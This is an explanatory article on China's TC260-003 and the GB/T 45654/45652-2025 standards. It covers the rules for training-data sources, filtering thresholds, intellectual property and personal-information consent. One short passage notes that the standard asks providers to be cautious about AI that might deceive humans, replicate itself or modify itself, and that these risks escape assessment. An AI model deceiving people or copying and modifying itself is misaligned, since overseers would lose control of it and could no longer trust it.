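# China's TC260-003 Rules on Training Data: Sources, Intellectual Property, Personal Information and Annotation

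## What is TC260-003, and whom do its training-data rules bind?

TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, is a Chinese technical document on the safety of chatbots, image generators and other generative AI services. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) issued it on 29 February 2024. The committee writes standards under the Standardization Administration of China. Most of the document concerns the model and how the service is run, but chapter 5 covers where a company may collect training data, whose rights it must respect, and how workers must label the data. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, now carries most of the same rules and has been in force since 1 November 2025.

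The rules are based on a regulation, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023. Article 7 sets general duties on training data, including lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. TC260 wrote its document to support the Measures. It turns these broad duties, which give an engineer little to check, into percentages, sample sizes and records that a company must keep.

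TC260-003 is called both *Basic Security Requirements* and *Basic Safety Requirements* in English because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". The drafters chose "security" for their own English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the standard English translation as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its translators mostly chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse.

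### Legal force

The cover of TC260-003 classes it as a technical document of the committee, TC260. It is not a law or a national standard, and it contains no penalties. TC260 nonetheless describes its contents as requirements "that providers must follow", and companies have to take them seriously because of filing, the procedure by which a provider submits its service to the authorities together with a safety assessment report. Under chapter 4, a provider that files assesses itself by the method in chapter 9 and submits the result. The authorities can then use TC260-003 as a reference when they judge the service.

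In CSET's English translation, providers "should" carry out this assessment, which makes it look optional. TC260's Chinese original has no such word there and simply states what a provider does when it files. The difference matters because the document uses "shall" (*ying*) for requirements and "should" (*yi*) for recommendations, and failing a recommendation does not affect the overall conclusion of the assessment. Both words can appear in one sentence, as in the rule that a provider's library of banned keywords shall be comprehensive and should hold at least 10,000 entries. A provider with 8,000 well-chosen keywords has missed only the recommendation.

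For every clause in chapters 5 to 8, the provider records one of three results:

- **Conforms.** The provider needs sufficient evidence to back this up.
- **Does not conform.** The provider must give the reasons. It can add that a different measure of its own achieves the same effect, with proof, or it can describe what it has done so far and how it plans to meet the requirement later.
- **Not applicable.** This also needs a reason. A company that buys no commercial data, for example, could enter it against the clauses on commercial data.

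The report then needs an overall conclusion. The service fully meets the requirements if every clause conforms or does not apply, partially meets them if some clauses fail, and meets none of them if all fail. The middle category covers both a provider with one missing record and a provider with dozens of failures. TC260 attached no consequence to any of the three conclusions, so the authorities who receive the filing decide whether a partial result is good enough.

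A provider may hire an outside agency to do the assessment. If it does the work itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report: the company's legal representative; the person in overall charge of the assessment, who must be a main manager of the company or its head of cybersecurity; and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part, who must be a main manager or the head of legal affairs. A legal representative who also holds one of the other two roles can sign in both capacities, with a separate note explaining this. Senior managers therefore sign off on claims about crawling logs and consent forms that they are unlikely to have looked at themselves.

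The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, drops much of this procedure. In its full Chinese text, each item is either compliant or non-compliant, some items are optional, and there is no rule on signatures. The authorities may still ask for signatures on their own forms.

### Who counts as a provider, and what counts as corpus

A provider is an organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service through an interactive interface, a programmable interface (an API) or something similar. TC260-003 covers only services offered to the public within mainland China, excluding Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The definition therefore depends on who can use the service, regardless of where the company trained the model. It would cover a foreign firm whose chatbot is open to the mainland public, but not a Chinese firm that builds a model purely for its own staff. TC260 did not address the harder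 case of a laboratory that publishes a model's weights for others to download but runs no service itself.

GB/T 45654-2025 has a slightly different definition, without the words about mainland China. This probably changes little in practice, because the standard exists to support a mainland filing system.

Providers have to file only if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase Chinese internet regulation uses for services that can shape opinion or move people to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) counted 1,245 completed filings for generative AI services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October. It counted another 955 applications and features under registration, a separate procedure that its local offices run for products that directly call a model someone else has already filed. These products may well have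 no training data of their own to assess.

TC260-003 calls training data "corpus" and defines it as all data that serves directly as input to a model's training. This includes data for pre-training, when the model learns general knowledge from a very large body of data, and for later training that adapts it to particular uses. GB/T 45654-2025 uses the term "training data" and defines it the same way in substance. The definition applies to small companies as well as big laboratories. If a firm fine-tunes another company's model on 20,000 customer-service transcripts, those transcripts are its corpus. Data vendors and labelling contractors are not providers just because they supply the data, so the rules affect them only indirectly, through what the provider must require of them.

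### The 31 risks

Much of chapter 5 depends on Appendix A, which lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The list is used to check both training data and the model's output.

| Group | Number of risks | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; endangering national security or harming the country's image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit |
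| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, and other grounds |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other commercial violations |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; breach of personal information rights; other rights |
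| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of a specific service | 2 | Content that is badly inaccurate, or that has no gross errors but is no help to the user, in services such as medical information or psychological counselling |

The first four groups contain 29 risks, which are mainly what TC260 means by "illegal and unhealthy information". The term comes from a December 2019 CAC regulation, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which named 11 types of illegal information and 9 types of unhealthy information. TC260-003 keeps that definition, but a note beneath it shifts the focus to the 29 risks. GB/T 45654-2025 drops the reference to the 11 and 9 types and keeps only the 29 risks.

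TC260 gives no reason for leaving out the last two risks, but a fairly natural one is that they arise only when someone uses a model for a demanding purpose. A vague web page about headaches doesn't itself break any rule, and a company collecting web pages can't tell whether the page is "unhelpful" until it knows what service the model will power. The company can, at least in principle, find the other 29 risks by examining the page itself.

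The category of "illegal and unhealthy information" is much broader than its name suggests, because it covers copyright and privacy violations as well as political content. An essay calling for the overthrow of the government, a pirated novel and a leaked list of phone numbers all count in the same way towards the 5 percent limit on such material in any one source. Chapter 5 still differs from an ordinary data-protection code, since political content comes first on the list of what the category includes.

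A second measure, the qualified rate, is the share of sampled items that show none of all 31 risks. A sample free of illegal and unhealthy information can therefore still have a lower qualified rate because of inaccuracy in, for example, a medical service.

In chapter 4, TC260 tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The list of risks in Appendix A has no separate entry for any of these, and the self-assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a provider can report full compliance without evaluating any of them. GB/T 45654-2025 does not repeat the chapter 4 passage.

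Appendix A has also changed status. It is "normative" in TC260-003, meaning part of the requirements, but "for reference" in the national standard. The change matters less than it seems to, because the national standard's binding clauses on data sources still use the appendix's list to define illegal and unhealthy information.

### The versions, and which one applies now

TC260 published the first draft for comment on 11 October 2023. That draft already listed more than 30 risks, in CSET's translation. The final text of February 2024 added, among other things, a duty to assess the supply chain for chips and software.

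Work on a national standard had begun before either text came out. Peng Zhang, of the newsletter Geopolitechs, traces reports on the project to TC260's big-data working group and to a panel of reviewers in August and September 2023. The drafting group last revised the draft in response to feedback received by 14 May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, dates the proposal to 17 May in its entry for the draft standard (2024). The technical document seems to have given regulators something to use while the slower national standard was being developed.

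The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the finished standard, which appears in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), together with two companion texts. These are the *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), which takes its 29 risks from GB/T 45654-2025, and the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025). According to the main standard's introduction, providers may use both alongside it when they want more detail.

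| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 draft | 11 October 2023 | Draft for comment |
| TC260-003 | 29 February 2024 | Technical document of TC260 |
| Draft of GB/T 45654 | 17 May 2024 | Draft for comment |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (basic requirements) | Issued 25 April 2025, in force 1 November 2025 | Recommended national standard |
| GB/T 45652-2025 (training data) | Issued 25 April 2025, in force 1 November 2025 | Recommended national standard |
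| GB/T 45674-2025 (annotation) | Issued 25 April 2025, in force 1 November 2025 | Recommended national standard |

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended. Mandatory standards have plain "GB", as with GB 45438-2025, the *Labeling Method for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company is therefore formally free not to follow GB/T 45654-2025, but one that needs the CAC to accept its filing can't easily decline, since the standard's introduction lists support for filing among its purposes.

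Filings in late 2026 very probably use GB/T 45654-2025, and the best evidence is that same introduction. The standard is newer than TC260-003, builds on it for the same purpose, and has been in force for over a year. Official confirmation is harder to find, because the CAC's November 2026 notice cites only the Interim Measures as the basis for filing, and GB/T 45654-2025 does not state that it replaces TC260-003.

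A mandatory version does not seem to be close. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards on 27 June 2026. The first is a set of basic security requirements for AI agents, which TC260 is to prepare for the CAC within 18 months, but none covers generative AI services in general. On 30 July 2026 the agency issued another list, which includes two more mandatory standards for TC260 to write, on classifying online abuse and on the security of smart toys, but again nothing on generative AI services. The agency issues these plans in batches, so a later one could still include them. Making a recommended standard mandatory would also have a precedent, since the June list includes a mandatory standard on fitting orthopaedic braces that will replace a recommended one from 2024.

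## How does a provider decide which sources it may use?

Under TC260-003, a provider checks its training data several times, first source by source and then as a whole.

| Step | What the provider does | Limit | If the data misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collecting | Assesses the source | At most 5 percent illegal and unhealthy information | It must not collect from the source |
| After collecting | Checks the data it collected from the source | At most 5 percent illegal and unhealthy information | It must not train on data from the source |
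| Filtering | Screens the whole corpus with keywords, classifiers (models that sort items into categories) and manual spot checks | No figure | Not applicable |
| Manual test | Has people check at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus | At least 96 percent qualified | Not stated |
| Technical test | Runs keywords and classifiers on a random sample of at least 10 percent of the corpus | At least 98 percent qualified | Not stated |

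### The 5 percent limit

The first check keeps a provider from collecting data it could never use. The second is needed because a crawler may collect material that was not in the sample of the website reviewed beforehand, such as comment threads and old forum pages.

If a source fails the check because 6 percent of its material is bad, the provider also loses the other 94 percent. It is unclear whether the provider may clean such a source and check it again. The Chinese wording of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) suggests that it may not, because the check applies to the data as collected and the ban covers the source.

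The final text of February 2024 does not require providers to keep a blacklist of sources, though accounts of the rules often mention one. The blacklist comes from the October 2023 draft. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) required each provider to blacklist any source above the 5 percent limit and to train on nothing from the list. The South China Morning Post's *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models* described the proposal correctly at the time. The draft had no procedure for taking a source off the list. The final text keeps the limit, but a provider assesses a source when it wants to collect from it, so a website that has cleaned up its forums can pass.

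Neither TC260-003 nor the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a sample size for these checks on individual sources. The national standard (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, 2025, in Chinese) adds only that the sampling must be random and that the provider can check the sample by hand, by keyword or with a classifier.

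The missing sample size matters because a small sample can easily give the wrong result. Suppose 7 percent of the items in a source are bad, so it ought to fail. A random sample of 100 will contain five or fewer bad items about 29 percent of the time, and the source will pass. With a sample of 1,000, the chance of a wrong pass falls below 1 percent. A source with 4 percent bad items ought to pass, but it will fail about 21 percent of the time with a sample of 100. The rules also don't prohibit a provider from drawing a second sample if the first one fails, and with two samples of 100, the 7 percent source has a roughly even chance of passing at least once.

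Under the reference method in GB/T 45654-2025, an outside assessor draws at least 10 percent of the provider's assessment records, reads the share of bad material recorded in each, and checks what the provider did about any source above the limit. The assessor doesn't have to sample the source again, and so may not notice if a recorded share is wrong.

### What counts as one source

TC260-003 does not define "source". In GB/T 45654-2025, a note to the 5 percent rule gives a domain name, a data provider and an open-source training dataset as examples of sources. These differ greatly in size, and the choice between them can decide whether data passes.

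A hypothetical web crawl covers 1,000 domains with the same number of pages each. In 900 of them, 1 percent of the pages are bad, and in the other 100, 30 percent are. If the provider treats the crawl as one open-source dataset, 3.9 percent of all pages are bad and everything passes, including the 100 bad domains. If it treats each domain as a source, those 100 fail, and the remaining 900 are 99 percent clean, which is enough for both final tests without any filtering.

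Judging by domain gives a much cleaner corpus but takes far more work. A provider wanting 100 pages from each of a million domains would have to check 100 million pages, which only software could do. Very small domains would also fail more easily, since one bad page out of ten is already 10 percent.

The texts partly settle this. Some open datasets are lists of web addresses, and a provider that wants the linked content must treat it as data it collected itself. That rule is mainly about permissions, but it suggests that the provider should assess the websites rather than the list. For a dataset that already contains the pages' text, the note in GB/T 45654-2025 seems to allow a single assessment of the whole dataset.

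TC260 also wrote its final tests in terms of items (*tiao*) without defining how large an item is. A provider could count a long novel with one obscene paragraph as a single bad item, or count each paragraph separately and find perhaps one bad item among 2,000. Two companies could therefore report quite different percentages for the same library.

### Filtering and the final tests

A provider must also filter the data from sources that pass. TC260's Chinese text requires it to thoroughly filter the entire corpus for illegal and unhealthy information. In English, the clause seems to require filtering out "all illegal and unhealthy information", but in Chinese the word for "all" (*quanbu*) modifies "corpus". The Chinese reading fits better with the final tests, which tolerate a few percent of bad items.

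Keywords are the crudest filter. TC260-003 recommends a library of at least 10,000, a minimum that the October 2023 draft made a requirement. The library must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups of Appendix A. TC260 recommends at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group (violations of "socialist core values") and at least 100 for each of the nine in the second (discrimination). These minimums add up to 2,500, so a provider can choose what the other 7,500 keywords cover. It should also update the library at least once a week.

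Keywords need not cover commercial violations or violations of personal rights, probably because keywords are poor at detecting them. For example, a pirated novel contains the same words as a licensed copy. Classifiers must cover all 31 risks, but TC260 did not set a minimum accuracy for the classifiers.

Filtering matters because a corpus can fail the final tests even if every source is under the 5 percent limit. Suppose a provider has two sources of 500,000 items each, one with 1 percent bad items and the other with 4.9 percent. Both sources pass, but together they contain 29,500 bad items in a million, so the corpus is 97.05 percent clean. That meets the 96 percent mark in the manual test but misses the 98 percent mark in the technical test. To reach 98 percent, the provider has to remove about 9,700 bad items, or a third of them. If both sources had 4.9 percent bad items, the corpus would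 be 95.1 percent clean and should fail both tests.

This example ignores that the 5 percent limit covers 29 risks and the qualified rate covers 31. If some items showed only the two extra risks, the qualified rate would be lower than 97.05 percent.

The example also assumes that the software makes no mistakes. A weak classifier makes the technical test easier to pass. One that missed a third of the bad items and raised no false alarms would rate the same corpus 98.03 percent clean, and the provider would pass without filtering anything. A provider can also filter and test the corpus with the same classifier, but the test will then find little, because the classifier has already removed nearly everything it can recognise. The manual test is the better safeguard here, even though its pass mark is lower. TC260 did not explain the two pass marks, but people presumably notice things that software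 misses, so the same corpus should score lower when people check it.

Some press coverage mistakenly combined the manual test with the 5 percent limit. AIPressRoom's *China's plan to judge the safety of generative AI*, apparently a repost of MIT Technology Review's *China has a new plan for judging the safety of generative AI* (2023), said companies should sample 4,000 items "from one source" and blacklist that source if over 5 percent were bad. Both the October 2023 draft and the final text draw the 4,000 items from the total corpus. A company with 1,000 sources would have to check 4 million items by hand under the press version, but only 4,000 under the actual rule.

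A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure the overall rate fairly well, however big the corpus. If 4.5 percent of the items were bad, the corpus would pass the manual test only about 7 percent of the time. The sample is much less useful for finding rare material. If one item in 10,000 explained how to build a bomb, the sample would have a 67 percent chance of including none of them.

GB/T 45654-2025 uses the same figures but applies them to each type of data separately. A company that uses text, images, audio and video therefore checks at least 16,000 items by hand. The binding clause requires the provider to filter all data before training. The 96 and 98 percent thresholds and the size of the keyword library appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

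The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), the companion standard numbered GB/T 45652-2025, is more detailed. It requires a provider to have separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language, and filters suited to images, audio and video. It repeats the 96 and 98 percent tests for the whole corpus but adds a stricter one. An assessor draws at least 1,000 items that the provider has already processed, and each must be free of illegal and unhealthy information unless the provider recorded the problem and kept the item out of training. A corpus that is exactly 98 percent clean would have about 20 bad items in a sample of 1,000, and the provider would fail if it had missed even one. The drafters did not explain how the two tests fit together, and a company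 that follows both standards would be wise to aim well above 98 percent.

### Several sources, and the 1 percent floor

A provider must have more than one source for every language and every type of data, such as text, images, audio and video. TC260 gave no reason, but the rule is probably meant to keep a model from depending on one publisher's errors and opinions.

A big laboratory can easily find multiple sources of text in Chinese or English, but this is harder in a language with only one decent dataset. A small company that fine-tunes a model only on its own customer-service transcripts has one source of Chinese text, so on a literal reading it fails the requirement for multiple sources in each language.

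A company could also satisfy the rule by taking 99.99 percent of its Chinese text from one supplier and a few pages from another. GB/T 45652-2025 prevents this by requiring each source of a given type of data to supply at least 1 percent of that type. Text in each language counts as a separate type, as do code, images, audio and video. The draft that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published in April 2024 required several sources for each type but set no minimum share.

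The floor can't sensibly apply to domains. If each source must supply at least 1 percent, there can be no more than 100 sources for each type of data. A company could then take English text from at most 100 websites, and an ordinary web crawl would include thousands that fall below the floor. Yet a domain name is the first example of a source in GB/T 45654-2025.

The drafters very probably had larger units in mind. In its list of expected results, the Standardization Administration of China ties the floor to open-source datasets, with at least two sources of each type. If a source here means a dataset or a supplier, the floor is workable, although it still makes it harder to use small, high-quality collections. If a set of textbooks supplied 5 billion of a company's trillion words of English, or 0.5 percent, the company would have to find more textbooks, count them together with other material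 from the same supplier, or leave them out. None of these options has an obvious safety purpose.

### Domestic and foreign data

A provider that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" translates *jingwai*, which means outside the borders of mainland China and, as CSET's translators point out, includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The clause concerns where data comes from, whatever its language, so a Chinese-language newspaper from Taiwan is a foreign source, and an English-language dataset from a university in Beijing is presumably domestic. CSET's introduction to the October 2023 TC260 draft, however, described the rules as requiring more foreign-language content.

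The draft required every provider to mix domestic and foreign sources, so training only on mainland data would have broken the rule. Since February 2024, this requirement has applied only "if it is necessary to use" foreign data. A provider may now train a model entirely on domestic data, but if it uses foreign data, it must also include domestic data.

No version gives a ratio of foreign to domestic data. A company that used 90 percent foreign data could argue that this is reasonable for a model meant to write English or computer code, but if the authorities disagreed, neither side would have a figure to cite.

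GB/T 45652-2025 adds that the mixing must happen within the same training batch, and the reference method in GB/T 45654-2025 includes a similar check. "Batch" seems to mean something larger here than the small group of examples processed in one step, which is what it often means in machine learning, because providers must also store each batch separately and label it so that they can trace its contents. On that reading, a company couldn't train first on a large foreign web crawl and add Chinese material in a later stage, even if the totals were balanced.

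### Blocked information

TC260-003 also bans providers from training on any information that Chinese cybersecurity laws, regulations or policy documents require the authorities or companies to block, with no 5 percent allowance. This probably covers mainly material from abroad. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the Cybersecurity Law lets government agencies block information from outside China if its transmission breaks Chinese law.

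The October 2023 draft mentioned only laws, and named Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law as an example. The final text dropped that reference and added policy documents. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* calls this a stricter and more ambiguous rule, which seems right, since a company can look up a law more easily than it can find every policy document. (Geopolitechs gives the article as number 15, apparently a slip for 50. The number may have changed again since, because the amended law that took effect on 1 January 2026 has a new Article 20, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).)

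The scope of the ban is also unclear. If the authorities block a whole foreign encyclopedia because of some of its articles, a provider could read the clause as banning only those articles or the entire site, including its pages on chemistry. The Chinese text refers to "information", not websites, which favours the narrower reading, but a cautious provider might avoid the site anyway.

GB/T 45654-2025 has no such ban. Its Chinese text from the Standardization Administration of China has clauses on choosing, mixing and tracing sources, but none on blocked information. The ban is also absent from GB/T 45652-2025 and from the draft of GB/T 45654-2025 that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published in May 2024. The agencies gave no reason for the change.

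Dropping the clause does not make blocked material safe to use. The Cybersecurity Law still applies, and much of what the authorities block for political reasons would also count as illegal and unhealthy information. The national standard changes how a provider handles a source that contains a small amount of such information. The provider can collect from the source if no more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or unhealthy, but must then filter that content out.

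## What permission does a provider need from rights holders and individuals?

TC260-003 requires providers to have proof of permission for each kind of data, a system for managing intellectual property, and a legal basis for using personal information. These requirements are needed because a source can pass every content check and still contain material that the provider has no right to use.

### Proof for each kind of data

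TC260 sorts training data into four categories by how the provider obtained it. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps these categories, and the Standardization Administration of China added a reference method for checking each one.

| Kind of data | What the provider needs under TC260-003 | What an assessor samples under GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source | An open-source licence or another authorisation document | At least 10 percent of the datasets |
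| Self-collected (crawled from the web or produced in-house) | Collection records, and no data that others have clearly put off limits | At least 1,000 items for records such as timestamps, then 100 of those for forbidden data |
| Commercial | A valid contract, the supplier's assurances on source, quality and security with evidence, and the provider's own review of all this | At least 10 percent of the transaction records |
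| User input | A record of the user's authorisation | At least 10 percent of the items, or at least 1,000 |

A single failure in any of these samples makes the provider non-compliant on the whole check.

For open-source data, TC260-003 requires a provider only to "have" the licence. Read literally, this would let a company train a commercial chatbot on data licensed only for research, as long as it kept a copy of the licence. GB/T 45654-2025 fixes this by requiring the provider to comply with the licence or get separate authorisation. Neither text deals with datasets whose compilers don't own the copyright in the contents. Someone who copies news articles into a dataset can license their own work in compiling it, but not the newspapers' copyright.

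Robots.txt is a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers can ignore it, but TC260 treats it as a clear refusal, along with other technical barriers to crawling. A ban that appears only in a website's terms of use may also count, because the clause covers anything that others have clearly declared off limits, but TC260's examples for web pages are all technical. If a website starts blocking crawlers after a company has copied it, the company would need a timestamped record to show that it made the copy first.

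The check for forbidden data is fairly weak. If 1 percent of a company's self-collected items came from pages that bar crawlers, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37 percent of the time. A robots.txt file that allows crawling also proves little about copyright, because the operator of a pirate library can allow every crawler. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, warn that large-scale scraping of even a platform's public pages may count as unfair competition if it effectively replaces the platform's own service.

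For commercial data, the October 2023 draft required a contract and evidence that the data was legal. The final text also requires the supplier to give assurances and the provider to review them, so a warranty in the contract isn't enough alone. A company that buys a million scanned books would presumably want to see some of the publishers' licences.

A provider that trains on what users type must prominently tell them so and let them turn this use off. The TC260 draft required the setting to be within four clicks of the main screen. The final text gives four clicks as an example of a convenient method and allows others, such as a voice command. GB/T 45654-2025 keeps this wording, and assessors applying it also test whether the setting works.

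TC260 did not specify whether accepting a general user agreement counts as authorisation, or whether a provider must remove a user's earlier input after an opt-out. Users also can't authorise the use of everything they type. For example, a user who pastes in a colleague's medical report can't consent on the colleague's behalf.

The Standardization Administration of China's companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, requires more detailed records. A provider must record the web address, the dataset and its supplier, or the user that each sample came from, and attach this information to the sample itself. If it fine-tunes a model on text from another AI service, it must also record that service's provider and version and the date it obtained the text. With these records, a provider could find everything it had taken from a particular newspaper.

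### Managing intellectual property

TC260-003 requires a provider to adopt a strategy for managing intellectual property and to put someone in charge of it, for both the corpus and the model's output. Before training, the provider must identify the main infringement risks in the corpus. It may not train on data in which it finds infringement. If the corpus contains literary, artistic or scientific works, the provider should focus on copyright.

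The provider must also open a channel for complaints and update its strategy in response to complaints and changes in national policy. In its user agreement, it must warn users about the intellectual property risks of using generated content and set out who is responsible for identifying problems.

TC260-003 also recommends, but does not require, that a provider publish a summary of the parts of the corpus that involve intellectual property and let outsiders ask through its complaints channel how it has used the corpus. These are the measures most likely to help an author, who can hardly complain about training without knowing that it happened.

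The rules changed a good deal between versions.

| | October 2023 draft | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 | GB/T 45652-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before training | The person in charge identifies infringement | The provider identifies the main risks | No separate check | The provider identifies the main risks |
| Infringing data | Excluded | Excluded | Covered by a general duty not to infringe | Excluded |
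| Rights named | Copyright, trade secrets, trademarks, patents | Copyright, as an example | Intellectual property in general | Copyright, as the main focus |
| Public summary | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |

The draft told providers to look for trade secrets in commercial data and user input, where they are most likely to appear. An engineer might paste confidential code into a chatbot, for example. The final version drops this instruction, but trade secrets are still not safe to use because Appendix A lists their disclosure as a separate risk. The appendix covers trademarks and patents under infringement generally.

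The change in GB/T 45654-2025 matters more. It replaces a duty to look for the main infringement risks with a duty not to infringe. The new duty adds little because Chinese law already prohibits infringement, although it is stricter on paper, since a provider can breach it even after an honest search. The old duty required a company to check for risks at a particular time. The reference method doesn't restore that check, because it doesn't involve opening the training data. The assessor instead interviews the person in charge, reads the technical plan for handling infringement, and tests the service's responses to questions.

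Under GB/T 45652-2025, an assessor draws at least 1,000 processed items from the corpus and checks whether the provider has recorded and dealt with the main infringement risks. The rule on checking for infringement has therefore moved to this companion standard, where it is weaker because using the companion is optional. A provider that files under the main standard alone has no specific instruction to search its corpus for infringing works. Neither standard retains the public summary.

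CSET's introduction to its translation of the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China describes procedures for excluding copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. This overstates the clause, which prohibits infringement but does not mention explicit permission. The two requirements differ if the law allows some training without a licence, which is unsettled in China.

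### Is training on copyrighted works an infringement?

On 7 September, the Supreme People's Court (2026) published its *Opinions on the Lawful Adjudication of Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the first such rules from China's highest court, but chose not to settle the question of unlicensed training. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily (2026) that views on it differed too widely for a rule. The court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to their questions until it has more experience, according to People's Court Daily (2026).

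An Ranran (2026), in *Supreme Court Clarifies Rules for AI Intellectual Property Cases*, reports arguments for and against a copyright exception for training from a commentary by the court's staff. Supporters compare training to human learning and say that it usually doesn't reproduce the works, that it leaves their normal use unaffected, and that licensing millions of works from scattered owners would cost too much. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the fair-use provisions in copyright law do not cover training.

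The last objection seems the strongest on the law as it stands. High licensing costs don't show that an exception already exists, though they are a good reason for lawmakers to create one. Ye and colleagues think that loading works onto a server and storing them for training may well infringe the right of reproduction. Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, went further at a symposium in July, arguing that most AI training in China fails the legal test for fair use, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026).

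Other lawyers see more scope for training without permission. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe a test that considers whether the use transforms the work, how much the developer copies, and whether the result harms the work's market. Training could pass if the model only "memorises" works in its parameters, without spreading their content or replacing them.

Two court cases bear directly on training, although both concern small models of a single character.

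- **Ultraman, Hangzhou.** The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a claim against a platform whose users trained and shared image models of the Japanese superhero. These were LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular character or style. In a decision upheld on appeal on 30 December 2024, the court found the platform liable for contributory infringement. The platform should have known about the infringing training and failed to take effective measures, as Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains. It had to stop and pay 30,000 yuan. The courts nonetheless favoured a more lenient standard for data input and training, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, and refused to order the deletion of all related data, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright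 Infringement in China*.
- **Medusa, Shanghai.** A user uploaded pictures of Medusa, a character in a Chinese animated series, and used a platform's training tool to make a LoRA model of her. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) dates the first judgment, by Shanghai's Jinshan District Court, to 3 November 2025. A Shanghai court later upheld the finding that the user had infringed copyright by training and publishing the models, while the platform escaped liability, as MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports.

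The Medusa ruling comes closer to holding that training can infringe, but the user had also published the models, which were built solely to reproduce one character. Neither case settles whether a laboratory infringes copyright by training a general model on billions of web pages, where no single work matters much. A case in the Beijing Internet Court is much closer to that question. Four illustrators sued the developers of the image generator Trik in 2024 for training on their work, and the case was still pending when Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) appeared.

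Legislation has not filled the gap either. The Supreme People's Court noted in September that China had no dedicated AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, had said in May that it was working on comprehensive legislation, according to Phoebe Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026). In July the country's planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

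A provider can therefore recognise infringement only in clear cases. It must exclude a pirated novel and can use a properly licensed textbook, but it can't know whether using an ordinary news article from an open website would infringe.

The wording of TC260-003 makes this worse, because infringement "in the corpus" could cover only material that already infringes someone's rights, such as a pirated copy, or it could also cover lawful material whose copyright the provider would infringe by copying it for training. The narrower reading makes better sense of the rules as a whole. Infringing items count towards the 5 percent limit on each source, so if all unlicensed training infringed copyright, almost every news site and blog would be far above the limit. TC260 would then have had little reason to write rules on crawling websites. But this is an inference about what the drafters meant, and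 it wouldn't protect a company if an author sued.

Source records become important if an author sues. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions*, the author first has to show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how it trained the model. Source records can support that denial, but they can also document what the developer copied.

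### Consent for personal information

The final Chinese text of TC260-003 requires a provider to obtain consent "or" (*huozhe*) comply with other circumstances set out in law, so another legal ground can take the place of consent. CSET's English translation has "and" instead, which makes consent compulsory in every case. CSET's translation of the October 2023 draft had "or", but its translation of GB/T 45654-2025 repeats the "and". The Chinese texts of GB/T 45654-2025 and GB/T 45652-2025 both use "or".

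The Chinese wording is also consistent with the Personal Information Protection Law, whose Article 13 lists consent as only one of seven grounds for using personal information. Others include performing a contract with the person, carrying out a legal duty, and making reasonable use of information that the person has made public or that is otherwise lawfully public. This last ground matters most for web data. It could cover a professor's online CV, for example, but not a leaked customer list.

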